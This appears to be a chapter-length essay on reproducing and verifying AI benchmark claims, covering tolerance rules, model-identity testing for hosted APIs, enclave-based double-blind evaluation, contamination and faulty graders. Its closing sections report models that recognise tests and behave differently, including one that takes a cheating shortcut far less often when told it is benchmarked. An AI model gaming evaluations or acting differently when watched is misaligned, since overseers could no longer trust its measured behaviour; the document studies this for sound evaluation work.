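Artifact reviewers already judge agreement partly by whether a paper's main claims still hold. The data storage conference USENIX FAST, in its *FAST '26 Call for Artifacts*, asks reviewers to obtain results "within an allowed tolerance" that supports the paper's main claims. *Artifact Badges*, from the European software conference group ETAPS, allows a tolerance acceptable for the type of experiment, provided that differences don't change the main claims. SIGMOD expects the overall behaviour to match, for instance that one algorithm is significantly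 faster than another. SPIN's *Artifact Evaluation* tells reviewers to "focus on trends rather than the exact numbers". None of these passages gives a numerical tolerance. Neither does the sysartifacts checklist for the Reproduced badge at a 2026 ACM conference, which asks for well-documented scripts that run each experiment.

Judging by eye works reasonably well for systems papers. A reviewer with a slower computer will get different times, but can still check whether the new method is three times as fast as the old one, as the paper claims. AI scores are harder to judge this way because the leads that developers advertise are often only a few points. A reviewer who decides what is close enough after seeing a rerun score of 68% can also easily find a reason to accept it, such as that the model is still clearly good at coding.

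Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBridge*, replace this judgement with a fixed rule. For each published number in a set of machine learning papers, five people independently re-ran the experiment. The rule takes the mean of their five results and allows a margin of

2.78 × *s* × √(1 + 1/5), or 1% of the mean if that is larger,

where *s* is the standard deviation of the five results. Without the 1% minimum, this is a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a sixth result should fall 95% of the time. Of 1,463 published numbers, 1,029 fell within the range. Another 183 came from experiments that ran but gave incompatible results, and the remaining experiments could not be completed.

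The rule, from November 2026, is two-sided, so a result fails if it is above or below the range, even when higher is better. An unexpectedly good result is a sign that someone ran a different experiment, perhaps on easier data or with access to the answers. By the same reasoning, an outsider who gets 78% on the invented test has not reproduced the 72%. Someone who only wants to know whether the developer exaggerated could use a one-sided rule, but it would not reveal that the two setups were different.

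Like the range used by Angermeir and colleagues, the rule has the weakness of being more lenient when the re-runs are less consistent. Suppose five outsiders get 67%, 68%, 68%, 68% and 69% on the invented test. The range is 65.8% to 70.2%, and the developer's 72% fails. If they get 66%, 67%, 68%, 69% and 70% instead, the mean is the same, but the range widens to between 63.2% and 72.8%, and the 72% passes. In Wang and colleagues' data, 328 of the 1,029 compatible numbers had re-runs that spanned more than 10% of the published value. An equivalence test with a fixed tolerance is stricter when re-runs are less consistent, because the confidence interval is wider and harder to fit within the tolerance.

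## Proving which model was tested while weights and questions stay secret

Two matching scores mean little if the testers ran different models. An outsider can rule this out when the weights are open. The developer publishes a hash of the weight files, and the outsider downloads the files and checks that they produce the same hash. If even one weight differs, the hashes will not match. The outsider can also run the model on any suitable computer and keep a copy indefinitely.

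An outsider cannot hash the weights of a hosted model, because customers only send text and get text back. The provider can update, compress or retire the model, or change the software around it, and customers may not notice.

### How a hosted model changes

Providers often compress a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, which makes it cheaper to run. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 endpoints, each a provider's hosted version of the same open model, gpt-oss-120B. Accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition ranged from 41.5% to 51.0%. The six endpoints with 8-bit weights averaged 9 points lower than the 13 with 16-bit weights. AIME has only 30 questions, but the 8-bit endpoints also scored 5.5 points lower on a set of 500 mathematics problems, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

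Faulty servers can also lower a model's scores. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that users noticed worse answers from Claude in August and early September 2025. Anthropic found three bugs in its infrastructure, and its incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the problem as resolved on 17 September. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. An outsider who re-ran a Claude test that August could have got a lower score for reasons unrelated to the original test.

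A hosting company sometimes serves a different model under an old name. In January 2026, Together AI redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer one with 14 billion parameters. It announced the change in a public log, but a test script that used the old name would have kept running without an error.

Unofficial resellers are a greater risk. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting where their answers come from. Researchers had used these services in 187 papers. Of 24 endpoints at three of the services, 11 failed a check of the model's identity. On a medical test, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of the questions correctly through Google's interface, but about 37% through the resellers.

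### Testing whether two interfaces serve the same model

An outsider who has a trusted copy of a model can compare its answers with those of a hosted service. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this in four steps:

1. Send the same 25 prompts to the trusted copy and to the service, and collect about ten answers to each prompt from both.
2. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which they have the same token.
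3. Calculate *D* = *S*(copy, copy) + *S*(service, service) − 2*S*(copy, service), where *S* is the average similarity between answers from the two sources in brackets. If the sources are the same model, *D* should be close to zero.
4. Shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate *D*. If the real *D* is larger than 95% of the shuffled values, conclude that the sources differ.

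This procedure wrongly flags a faithful service about 5% of the time. In simulations with compressed and watermarked models, it had a median detection rate of 77.4%. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. The team audited 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models in the summer of 2024 and flagged 11. False alarms alone would account for one or two of these.

The test works poorly when only some of the answers come from another model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that when 20% of the answers were substituted, the test flagged the service only about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag a faithful one. But substituting 20% is enough to change a score. If a model that solves 67.5% of the invented developer's tasks handled 80% of them, and a stronger model that solves 90% handled the other 20%, the total score would be 72%.

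More queries help if the substitute's answers are recognisable. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) puts the number needed at

*m* = ln(1/*δ*)/(*εq*),

where *ε* is the share of requests that go to the substitute, *q* is the chance that one of its answers gives it away, and *δ* is the acceptable chance of seeing no such answer. With *ε* at 20%, *q* at 50% and *δ* at 5%, a tester needs about 30 queries. If *q* is only 20%, the number rises to 75. For a 4-bit version of a model with 4 billion parameters, every type of question the study tried revealed the compression. For smaller models, only some did.

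### Tracking changes over time

An outsider can also compare a service with its own past behaviour, which doesn't require a trusted copy of the model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x" and ask for a one-token reply and the probabilities of the most likely tokens. They average these probabilities over several requests and compare them across dates. In laboratory tests, this could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The team monitored 189 endpoints for over four months and found 37 likely changes. However, only 23% of the endpoints it could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return these probabilities.

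The later study by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues works without them. Its method looks for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied for first place, so that the model alternates between them even at temperature zero. A tiny change in the weights can break the tie, so that one token appears every time. Three new samples from an unchanged model would still all agree a quarter of the time (2 × 0.5³), so the method combines five prompts. Over 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints showed a lasting change, including Together AI's redirected Mistral model.

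Tracking can show that a model probably stayed the same between two test runs, but only if the tracking starts before the first run. It would not have helped with OpenAI's o3, because the version that OpenAI tested in December 2024 never went on sale. Tracking also can't identify the cause of a change it detects, which could be anything from a different model to a routine software update.

### False alarms and missing references

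Honest providers often have good reasons to change how they serve a model. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied six existing identity tests to services that really were running the open model Qwen3.5-27B, in nine legitimate configurations. Each test falsely flagged at least one configuration too often, and three rejected the model every time its reasoning mode was off. When Lu and colleagues compared services with the default configuration alone, quadrupling the number of tasks raised the average false-alarm rate of one group of their own measures from 24% to 37%, because a larger sample makes it easier to detect any difference, including one that doesn't matter.

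They propose that the provider list its permitted configurations in advance. The tester measures the model's behaviour in each one and rejects the provider's claim only if no single configuration explains all the evidence. This method kept false alarms within the intended limit in every setting they tried and separated real substitutes from honest services almost perfectly. The hypothetical developer could publish such a list with its 72% score.

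For a closed model, though, the reference has to come from the developer's own interface, so an outsider can catch a reseller that serves something else but can't establish which snapshot the developer tested. A trusted party could make a closer check if the developer gave it the weights. *DiFR* (2025) compares a service's tokens with those of a trusted copy that uses the same random seed, so random sampling doesn't hide small differences.

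### Two secrets in one test

Suppose an outside laboratory writes 500 new coding tasks and wants to keep them private so that they don't end up in training data and inflate later scores. If the laboratory tests a model through the developer's interface, the developer's servers receive every task in readable form. If it runs the model on its own computers, the developer has to hand over weights that may have been very expensive to produce.

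In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) call this a mutual privacy problem because each side needs something the other wants to keep secret. Some developers promise certain customers that they will not store requests, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this. The makers of ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, have responded by splitting their hidden questions into two sets. They tested o3 on a "semi-private" set that they accept might leak, and did not expose the fully private set.

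Developers can reasonably object to secret tests, because they often know best how to get good results from their own models. After an audit by the organisation now called METR, Anthropic staff wrote that they could have helped it find more concerning behaviour if they had known more about its methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could instead give evaluators more information and access. This would keep evaluators independent, although they might have to rediscover things the developer already knows.

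A neutral third party could hold both the weights and the questions and run the test. Both sides would need to trust that party completely, and the developer would have to give up some control. A secure enclave is meant to do the same job with a locked-down computer.

### How an enclave earns trust

The manufacturer of an enclave-capable chip builds secret numbers into it, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. While the enclave is running, the chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a temporary key, so even the computer's owner can't read it.

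Encryption is not enough, because the software inside could simply send the secrets out. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how each party can check the software before providing anything:

1. **Measurement.** As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control. The chip signs a report of the hashes, which is the attestation.
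2. **Reproducible builds.** A hash shows that a particular program is running, but not what it does. The source code therefore has to be public, and anyone who compiles it has to get an identical file, bit for bit. They can then calculate the hash the enclave should report.
3. **Verification.** Each party checks the chip's signature and compares the reported hashes with the expected ones. It also sends the enclave a fresh random number, which has to appear in the report. This prevents someone from reusing an old report.
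4. **Release.** If everything matches, each party sends its data through an encrypted channel whose key is tied to that report.

In the hypothetical example, the developer would release the weights at the last step, and the laboratory would release its 500 tasks. The enclave would then run the test, send out the agreed results and shut down.

Both sides may also want to hide some of their code. Trask and colleagues let them do so if software can confirm that the hidden parts use only approved functions, such as basic mathematical operations, that can't send data out of the enclave. The other side can then approve the code without reading all of it.

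This approach still requires some trust in the hardware. The chip's lowest-level software is closed, so nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild it, and a flaw in any layer could expose the weights or questions. Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to defeat the system deliberately, which is reassuring if neither has an interest in the result.

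### The Gemini pilot

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model (Isaac, Messing and Lum, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, 2026). AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which is one of Google's smaller models. *Double Blind Evals* is the technical paper on the pilot.

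AVERI used reserve questions from AILuminate, a safety test run by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these questions, which covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The Singapore institute used its own private questions about harmful content in a local context. Google streamed the model's weights into an enclave on its cloud service, and AVERI encrypted its questions, decrypted the answers and graded them itself. PySyft, software developed by the nonprofit OpenMined, managed the exchange. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that Google DeepMind saw neither the questions nor the answers, and that the evaluators did not see the weights.

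An earlier trial in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, used the public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public dataset. The Gemini pilot was a much more serious test because both sides had secrets to protect.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge three gaps. First, Gemini's software included proprietary functions, and replacing them with open ones would have taken too much engineering work, so AVERI couldn't inspect all the code or confirm that it used only approved functions. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Second, the enclave's operating system is open source, but each build includes private signing keys, so an outsider can't produce an identical copy to check the hash. Third, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

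These gaps matter more because Google owned the model, ran the cloud and verified the attestation. AVERI wanted to hide its questions from the company running the cloud, whereas the usual argument for enclaves assumes that company is neutral. The pilot still protects well against the questions accidentally ending up in training data, the danger that Google DeepMind's announcement emphasises. It protects less well against Google deliberately trying to read them. Using another company's cloud and an independent verifier would reduce that risk, though the proprietary code would still be a problem.

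The published procedure also doesn't establish that the weights in the enclave were the ones Google's customers use. Attestation covers the software, but the developer uploads the weights as data. The enclave could hash the weights and include the hash in its signed results. If the developer's public servers also ran in enclaves and reported the same hash, outsiders would know that both used the same weights. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that such guarantees may be possible in the longer term. For now, they propose giving each model version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about how it works. This would prevent confusion between versions, but the developer could still attach the identifier to the wrong model.

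The paper describes the set-up but gives no test score that readers could compare with anything Google has published. A useful next step would be to run a public test on the same model in the enclave and through the ordinary interface, and report whether the scores agree.

### The cost in speed

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5%, citing a 2023 article from the chip company NVIDIA. Newer measurements vary widely. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) used the same type of cloud machine as the pilot. Turning on the enclave protections cut total tokens per second by 15% for a model with 7 billion parameters and by 17.5% for one with 30 billion. (They report 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the lower speed.) The wait for the first token grew by 22% and 28%, respectively.

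Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that enclaves reduced performance by only 1–3% on newer B200 chips with well-configured software, but by 30–40% with some standard set-ups. Both work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits if enclaves look fast, but they identify a specific cause of the slowdown. Each instruction from the main processor to the graphics chip takes about 12 microseconds longer because it passes through an encrypted channel. In a simulation with 181 instructions per token-generation step, each step took 2.4 times as long. Bundling the instructions into one package reduced the increase to 4%.

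Even the H100 figures are tolerable for a test that runs once. A 17.5% drop in speed makes a ten-hour run take about twelve hours. But if the harness stops each task after a fixed time, a slower model will finish fewer tasks and score lower, so the tester should extend the time limit or cap tokens instead.

Model size is a harder problem. The pilot's model fitted on a single H100, but the largest models need many machines, and Trask and colleagues name this as the next milestone. Asad and Grunseid ran a model with 229 billion parameters across eight chips in one computer, but did not measure connections between computers. Trask and colleagues say the main bottleneck in the pilot was the human work of legal agreements and code review, rather than speed.

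### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets others verify a calculation without trusting a chip manufacturer. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then runs the model and produces a proof that the committed weights give a particular answer to a particular question. Anyone can check the proof without learning the weights. To prove the 72% score, the developer would need to do this for all 500 tasks and show that the agreed grader passes 360 of the answers.

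The method hides the weights but not the questions, because the developer still runs the test and sees them. Bucknall and colleagues point out that two 2024 proposals for private audits with zero-knowledge proofs assume that the model's owner can see the whole audit. The proofs are therefore better suited to public tests, where they could show that the score came from the committed snapshot. Like Keita and Homan's signed records, they would not reveal trial runs that the developer did not disclose.

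Producing the proofs takes a lot of computing. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an existing system, zkLLM, on the 7-billion-parameter model Llama-2-7B. Proving one inference took 388 seconds, and checking the proof took 2.4 seconds. If each of the 500 tasks needed one inference, the proofs would take about 54 hours. But a coding agent may call the model 50 times per task, which would bring the total to about 112 days unless the developer used several machines in parallel.

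Other recent work does not yet extend to the largest models. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately, so many computers can share the work. Its proofs are only about 6.9 kilobytes per layer, but that figure is for layers up to 768 numbers wide, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models of up to 13 billion parameters, but it proves how a model was trained, not how it scored on a test. Its times are also sums of separate measurements on synthetic data, not timings of complete proofs. Complete proofs of a model's answers are therefore realistic for models with a few billion parameters, while Trask and colleagues expect frontier models to exceed a trillion.

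*Towards Verifiable AI* proposes a check that needs less computation. The developer commits to every intermediate value in the calculation, which takes about 6 milliseconds, and then reveals the values along selected paths through the network. Verification takes about 12 milliseconds. But the developer also has to reveal the weights on those paths, so this is not a zero-knowledge proof, and repeated checks would disclose more and more of the model.

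### Publishing the design but not the questions

A simpler option is for a test's creators to keep the questions private and publish everything else a reader needs to judge the test. Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend a version of this in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* They recommend keeping a test's content private, including its questions, answers and scoring rules, while making its design public, meaning what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so.

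Truong and colleagues follow the example of the SAT, the American college admissions test. The College Board keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. AI tests need stricter secrecy because a developer's servers can store every question, whereas a student forgets most of them. Truong and colleagues therefore recommend replacing questions regularly and limiting how often each model is tested on them.

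The US standards agency NIST has long tested face recognition software in a similar way. Companies submit their software, and NIST runs it on images the companies never see and publishes detailed reports. This is close to the neutral third party that Bucknall and colleagues propose, and it works partly because NIST doesn't sell face recognition. Scale AI, which runs a set of private AI tests called SEAL, is less neutral because it also sells training data to AI developers. Even if Scale AI never leaks a question, its customers may train their models on tasks that resemble its test questions.

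Some researchers object to any secrecy because it gives an advantage to those with inside access and prevents others from finding mistakes. The second objection is serious, since almost nobody outside Epoch AI could have found the errors that it later corrected in FrontierMath. Other researchers would keep the test's design secret too, because developers can optimise for a test if they know what it measures. But then readers could not tell whether a "reasoning" test measured reasoning or mostly factual recall.

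Truong and colleagues go too far in treating the scoring rules as secret. They argue that developers can exploit a known rule, as some have with the public rating formula of Chatbot Arena, where users vote on anonymous answers. But when a test has right and wrong answers, readers need to know how many attempts the model had and how the tester counted refusals, and publishing those rules would not reveal any of the questions.

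A detailed public design would also let a second laboratory try to replicate a score with its own questions, without either laboratory revealing its set. If the second laboratory got 60% instead of 72%, readers would not know whether the model had seen the first set or the second set was harder. To find out, the laboratories could run several other models on both sets and see whether those models' scores fell by a similar amount.

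## Scores that reproduce and still mislead

A re-run with the right model, questions and settings repeats any error built into the test. On SWE-Bench Pro, CAIS came within 4 points of OpenAI's published scores when it used OpenAI's harness, so those scores reproduced fairly well. Yet OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the same test, estimates that about 30% of the test's 731 public tasks are broken. Running the same tasks through the same checking programs again could not have revealed this.

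A re-run also leaves four other errors in place: contamination, selective reporting, a weak link between the test and the ability it is meant to measure, and models detecting that they are being tested.

### Contamination

A model trained on a test's questions or answers may recall a solution instead of working it out, and it can do so in every re-run. Suppose the invented developer's model has memorised the solutions to 100 of the 500 tasks and can solve 65% of the other 400. It passes 100 + 260 = 360 tasks, or 72%. If it could have solved 65% of the 100 tasks without memorising the solutions, it would score 65% on unfamiliar tasks of the same kind.

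In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of contamination by training small language models from scratch on web text that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. With up to 10 copies, the models scored about as badly as those trained on none. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped almost to the maximum. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

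The team then made two new versions of the test, one that reworded each problem but kept its numbers and one that changed only the numbers. Either change lowered the contaminated models' scores to those of the clean models, which were close to zero. The contaminated models had memorised the solutions and learned no mathematics that carried over. An outsider can run this check on a commercial model without seeing its training data, but must check that the new versions are no harder than the originals. One way is to try both on a model trained before the test was published.

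Raising the temperature also exposed memorisation. An increase from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. A model reproducing a long solution from memory has to get every token right, and random sampling gives it many chances to produce a wrong one.

The largest model in the experiment had only 344 million parameters, and 100 copies of MATH made up about 2% of its training text. One hundred copies would be a far smaller share of a frontier model's training text, so the threshold does not transfer. Frontier models can also solve many of these problems without having memorized them, and the experiment could not show how real ability and memorization combine.

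OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives direct evidence that commercial models have memorised answers. The company had GPT-5 question three models about the benchmark's tasks for up to 15 turns each. All three (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) reproduced the original human fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them had a hidden test for a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not explicitly require. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that the parameter had appeared in a later version of the software. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, but it did not estimate how many points contamination had added to them.

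Finding a test in the training data does not establish that the score is inflated. Meta looked for overlaps between common tests and the training text of its Llama 3 models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a large estimated gain from this overlap on two tests of everyday reasoning, PiQA and HellaSwag. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the estimated contamination was 52%, but the estimated gain was almost zero.

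Outsiders rarely have the training data, so they need indirect methods to detect whether a model was trained on a test. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) uses the order of the questions. A model that was not trained on the test should not assign a higher probability to the published order than to a shuffled one, so a clearly higher probability is evidence of exposure. The method requires the probabilities that the model assigns to text, which many hosted models do not return. A negative result also does not rule out a few exposures. Trask and colleagues cite another study, from 2024, that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models. This is one reason they are interested in private question sets.

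### Publishing the best of many results

Chatbot Arena turns its users' votes on pairs of anonymous answers into a score for each AI model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested there shortly before releasing Llama 4. The site allowed some developers to do this and did not require them to publish every variant's score. The researchers disclose that several of them work at Cohere, a competitor whose models also appear on Chatbot Arena. They could not see the private variants' final scores, so they do not know how much Meta gained.

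They submitted their own variants to measure the possible gain. Two identical copies of one Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The first gap can only be luck, and the second may be partly luck too, since the margins of error overlap.

A developer can get 72% on the invented test by luck. Suppose it has 27 equally good snapshots that would each average 70% over many runs. In the earlier comparison of two runs of the same 500 tasks, the difference had a standard error of 1.4 points, which corresponds to about 1 point for each run. The highest of 27 independent results is, on average, about two standard deviations above the mean. The developer can therefore expect its highest-scoring snapshot to get about 72%, even though it is no better than the other 26.

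Fresh runs remove this advantage because the luck does not repeat. An outsider who retests the winning snapshot will get about 70% on average.

New runs do not help if the snapshots really differ and the winner happens to suit these tasks. Perhaps many of the 500 tasks come from one web framework and the winner is unusually good at it. The winner will then score 72% in every re-run but might score 69% on new tasks from a wider range of software. To detect this, the outsider needs new tasks as well as new runs.

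A developer can adapt a model to what Chatbot Arena's users ask and like, even though they submit new questions every day. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different shares of Chatbot Arena data. Raising the share from 0% to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built to resemble the site, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefit on other tasks was limited.

Neither new runs nor new questions reveal a test that the developer ran and left out of its report. To prevent such omissions, the developer has to publish a list of the tests and model snapshots before the results come in, and commit to publishing every score. Singh and colleagues similarly ask Chatbot Arena to ban the withdrawal of scores and set a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time. Outsiders can also choose the tests. When a company like Artificial Analysis runs a fixed set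 of tests on every model, developers have no say in which results appear, though the set may miss an area where a model is weak.

### Faulty questions and graders

OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro began with an automatic filter that looked at the instructions, the models' attempts and the checking programs, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents with access to the code then investigated each one several times before a researcher decided whether it was broken. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task. The review by agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the test), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%).

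Some checking programs required details that the task never mentioned, and others passed incomplete fixes. In other cases, the instructions left out a requirement or pointed towards the wrong behaviour. In one overly strict check from the earlier audit of SWE-bench Verified, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the task description, so a programmer who solves the problem but calls the function something else fails.

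The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro nevertheless rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. By the lower count, 72.6% of the tasks are sound, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 7.7% of the benchmark. It passed some of these because their tests were lax. On others, it may have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

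OpenAI has an interest in how people judge a test on which its own models compete, but after the audit it had to retract its February 2026 advice that other developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro. The reviewers examined only the flagged tasks, so the other 445 may also contain faults.

Graders also make mistakes on other kinds of test. Vaghasiya and colleagues had three experts read the full records of 496 attempts at tasks that require software tools, taken from four tests. The experts disagreed with the official verdict in 92 cases, or 18.5%. Some grading programs accepted only one sequence of steps when others would have worked, and some AI graders gave credit for actions that the model had only claimed to carry out. The team promotes a rival test, but it released the records so readers can examine them.

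If the invented test had the same error rate, about 93 of its 500 verdicts would be wrong. If all 93 were correct programs that the grader rejected, the true score would be about 91%. If all were broken programs that it accepted, the true score would be about 53%. The errors could also cancel out and leave the total at 72%, but the list of solved tasks would still be unreliable.

Grading the test's own reference solutions is a quick check. Schaeffer and colleagues did this with a widely used public harness and found that MATH's official solutions scored only about 70%, because the grading code had a bug. Until the developers fixed it in August 2025, laboratories using that code could have reproduced each other's scores exactly and all been wrong. However, this check would not have caught the "get_annotation" problem, because the reference solution uses the expected name. To catch that, the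 outsider needs several correct solutions by different people, plus some deliberately incomplete ones to see whether the grader rejects them. Reading a sample of full records catches more but takes longer, about 11 minutes per task for Vaghasiya and colleagues' experts.

### From a test score to a software engineer's work

If the 500 tasks are new to the model, the grader is sound and the developer has published everything, the result supports the claim that the model "scores 72% on this test". The developer might go further in a launch post and claim that the model can do a software engineer's work, but that conclusion requires several more inferences.

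The tasks in SWE-bench Verified are all reported problems from just 12 open-source Python projects. To conclude something about an engineer's job from a score on it, a reader has to assume that the result also holds for other faults in those projects, for other languages and private code, and for work other than repair, such as finding out what a customer wants or deciding that a feature is not worth building. Getting the same score on 500 new tasks of the same kind supports only the first of these assumptions.

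Construct validity is how well a test measures what it claims to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language model tests at six leading conferences up to 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity. Fewer than 10% of the tests used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2% of the papers compared their test with a more realistic setting. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages involve some judgement, since two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also does not cover companies' private tests.

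Even a test with excellent questions can mislead readers who generalize its results too far. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators and therefore uses numbers that are easy to work with. A high score is weak evidence that a model can solve problems with large numbers, where language models have more trouble.

One way to examine validity is to check whether tests with the same label rank models similarly. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 tests. Tests of one ability, such as reasoning, often agreed with tests of other abilities as closely as with each other. This may mean that the tests do not measure separate abilities, or that a strong model tends to be good at everything. Tests of the same safety property often agreed only weakly with each other.

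Their most striking case is the accuracy score on BBQ, a test of social bias. Its ranking of models was closer to the rankings from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests, so a model may do well on it largely because it reasons well. According to Desai and colleagues, this score is often the only measure of bias in recent commercial releases. A reader could reproduce the score and still know little about the model's bias.

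Correlations between tests cannot show that any of them predicts success in a real job. A more direct check of the coding claim would be to give the model a random sample of a company's incoming work, have the company's engineers review the results without knowing who wrote them, and compare the acceptance rate with that of human colleagues. The study would be expensive and its results would apply mainly to that company, but it would test the launch post's claim.

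### Models that recognise a test

Recent models often write that someone may be testing them. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that test awareness among Chinese models rose from almost none to nearly the level of American models in a few months.

A model that behaves differently when its input looks like a test will do so again in a re-run, because the same prompts and artificial files contain the same clues. The independent tester's result will match the developer's, but both may differ from what users experience.

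A model that suspects it is being tested may behave no differently, or may behave worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models, working as agents on long tasks, responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests, so the tests made them look less safe than they were. Telling a model that it was in a test had no significant effect, but telling it what the test was about did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the success rate in opposite directions. The models may therefore have done badly partly because they misread what the testers wanted.

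peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, got a different result with a different model. The forum post describes a task that offers an easy way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% and 53%). The author calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single line in a single artificial task. Still, a tester who used only the version with the extra line would have concluded that Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheats there.

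The evidence here is more about how models behave than what they can do. The possibility that a model hides an ability during a test belongs with the problem of weak elicitation and claims of inability.

To find out whether recognition distorts a result, someone has to compare the test with real use. OpenAI describes one method in *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*. Real conversations from a recent model are stripped of identifying details, and the new model writes the next reply, so it sees fewer signs of an artificial set-up. Outsiders do not have these conversations, but they can use public ones. OpenAI tested this by having five of its models write new final replies to about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. It then compared the rates of 19 kinds of bad behaviour with its best estimates for real use. OpenAI warns that older public conversations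 may miss current problems because people now use AI differently. An outsider would also need the developer's figures for real use to know how well the public conversations work as a substitute.

### Why a reproducible score is still worth having

Reproducibility ensures that people are arguing about the same result. That is the best reply to a critic who might call re-running a waste of effort because a score can pass every re-run and still mislead for any of these reasons.

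A critic might suspect that contamination inflated the 72%, reword all 500 tasks, run them in a home-made harness and get 65%. The developer could reasonably answer that the harness caused the drop, since GPT-5.4-mini scored 12 points lower in Terminus-2 than in Codex. But if the critic first gets about 72% on the original tasks in the same harness, the harness no longer explains the drop. Suppose 55 tasks pass only in the original wording and 20 pass only in the new one. The drop is 7 points with a paired standard error of 1.7, far too large for chance, and both sides can examine the 55 tasks to decide whether the new wording made them harder.

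The same holds for faulty questions. OpenAI's reviewers could point to a specific function name in a test because they had the tasks, the checking programs and the reference solutions. Others can look at the same lines and disagree. If the test were undisclosed, critics of its scores could only say that such faults might exist.

A reproduced score sounds more authoritative than an unconfirmed one, so readers may also put more trust in the claim built on it. An outside tester can reduce this risk by confirming only that the model scored about 72% on these 500 tasks under these conditions, and leaving the developer to defend any claim about software engineers.

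## Capability claims that have no test to re-run

Besides its 72%, the invented developer might report that its model gives novices little help with dangerous biology, that its agents finish half of the tasks its own researchers give them, that the model cannot break into a well-defended network, and that the overall risk is low. Outsiders have no question set and grader for re-testing any of these claims. The obstacle and the best substitute for a re-run differ for each claim.

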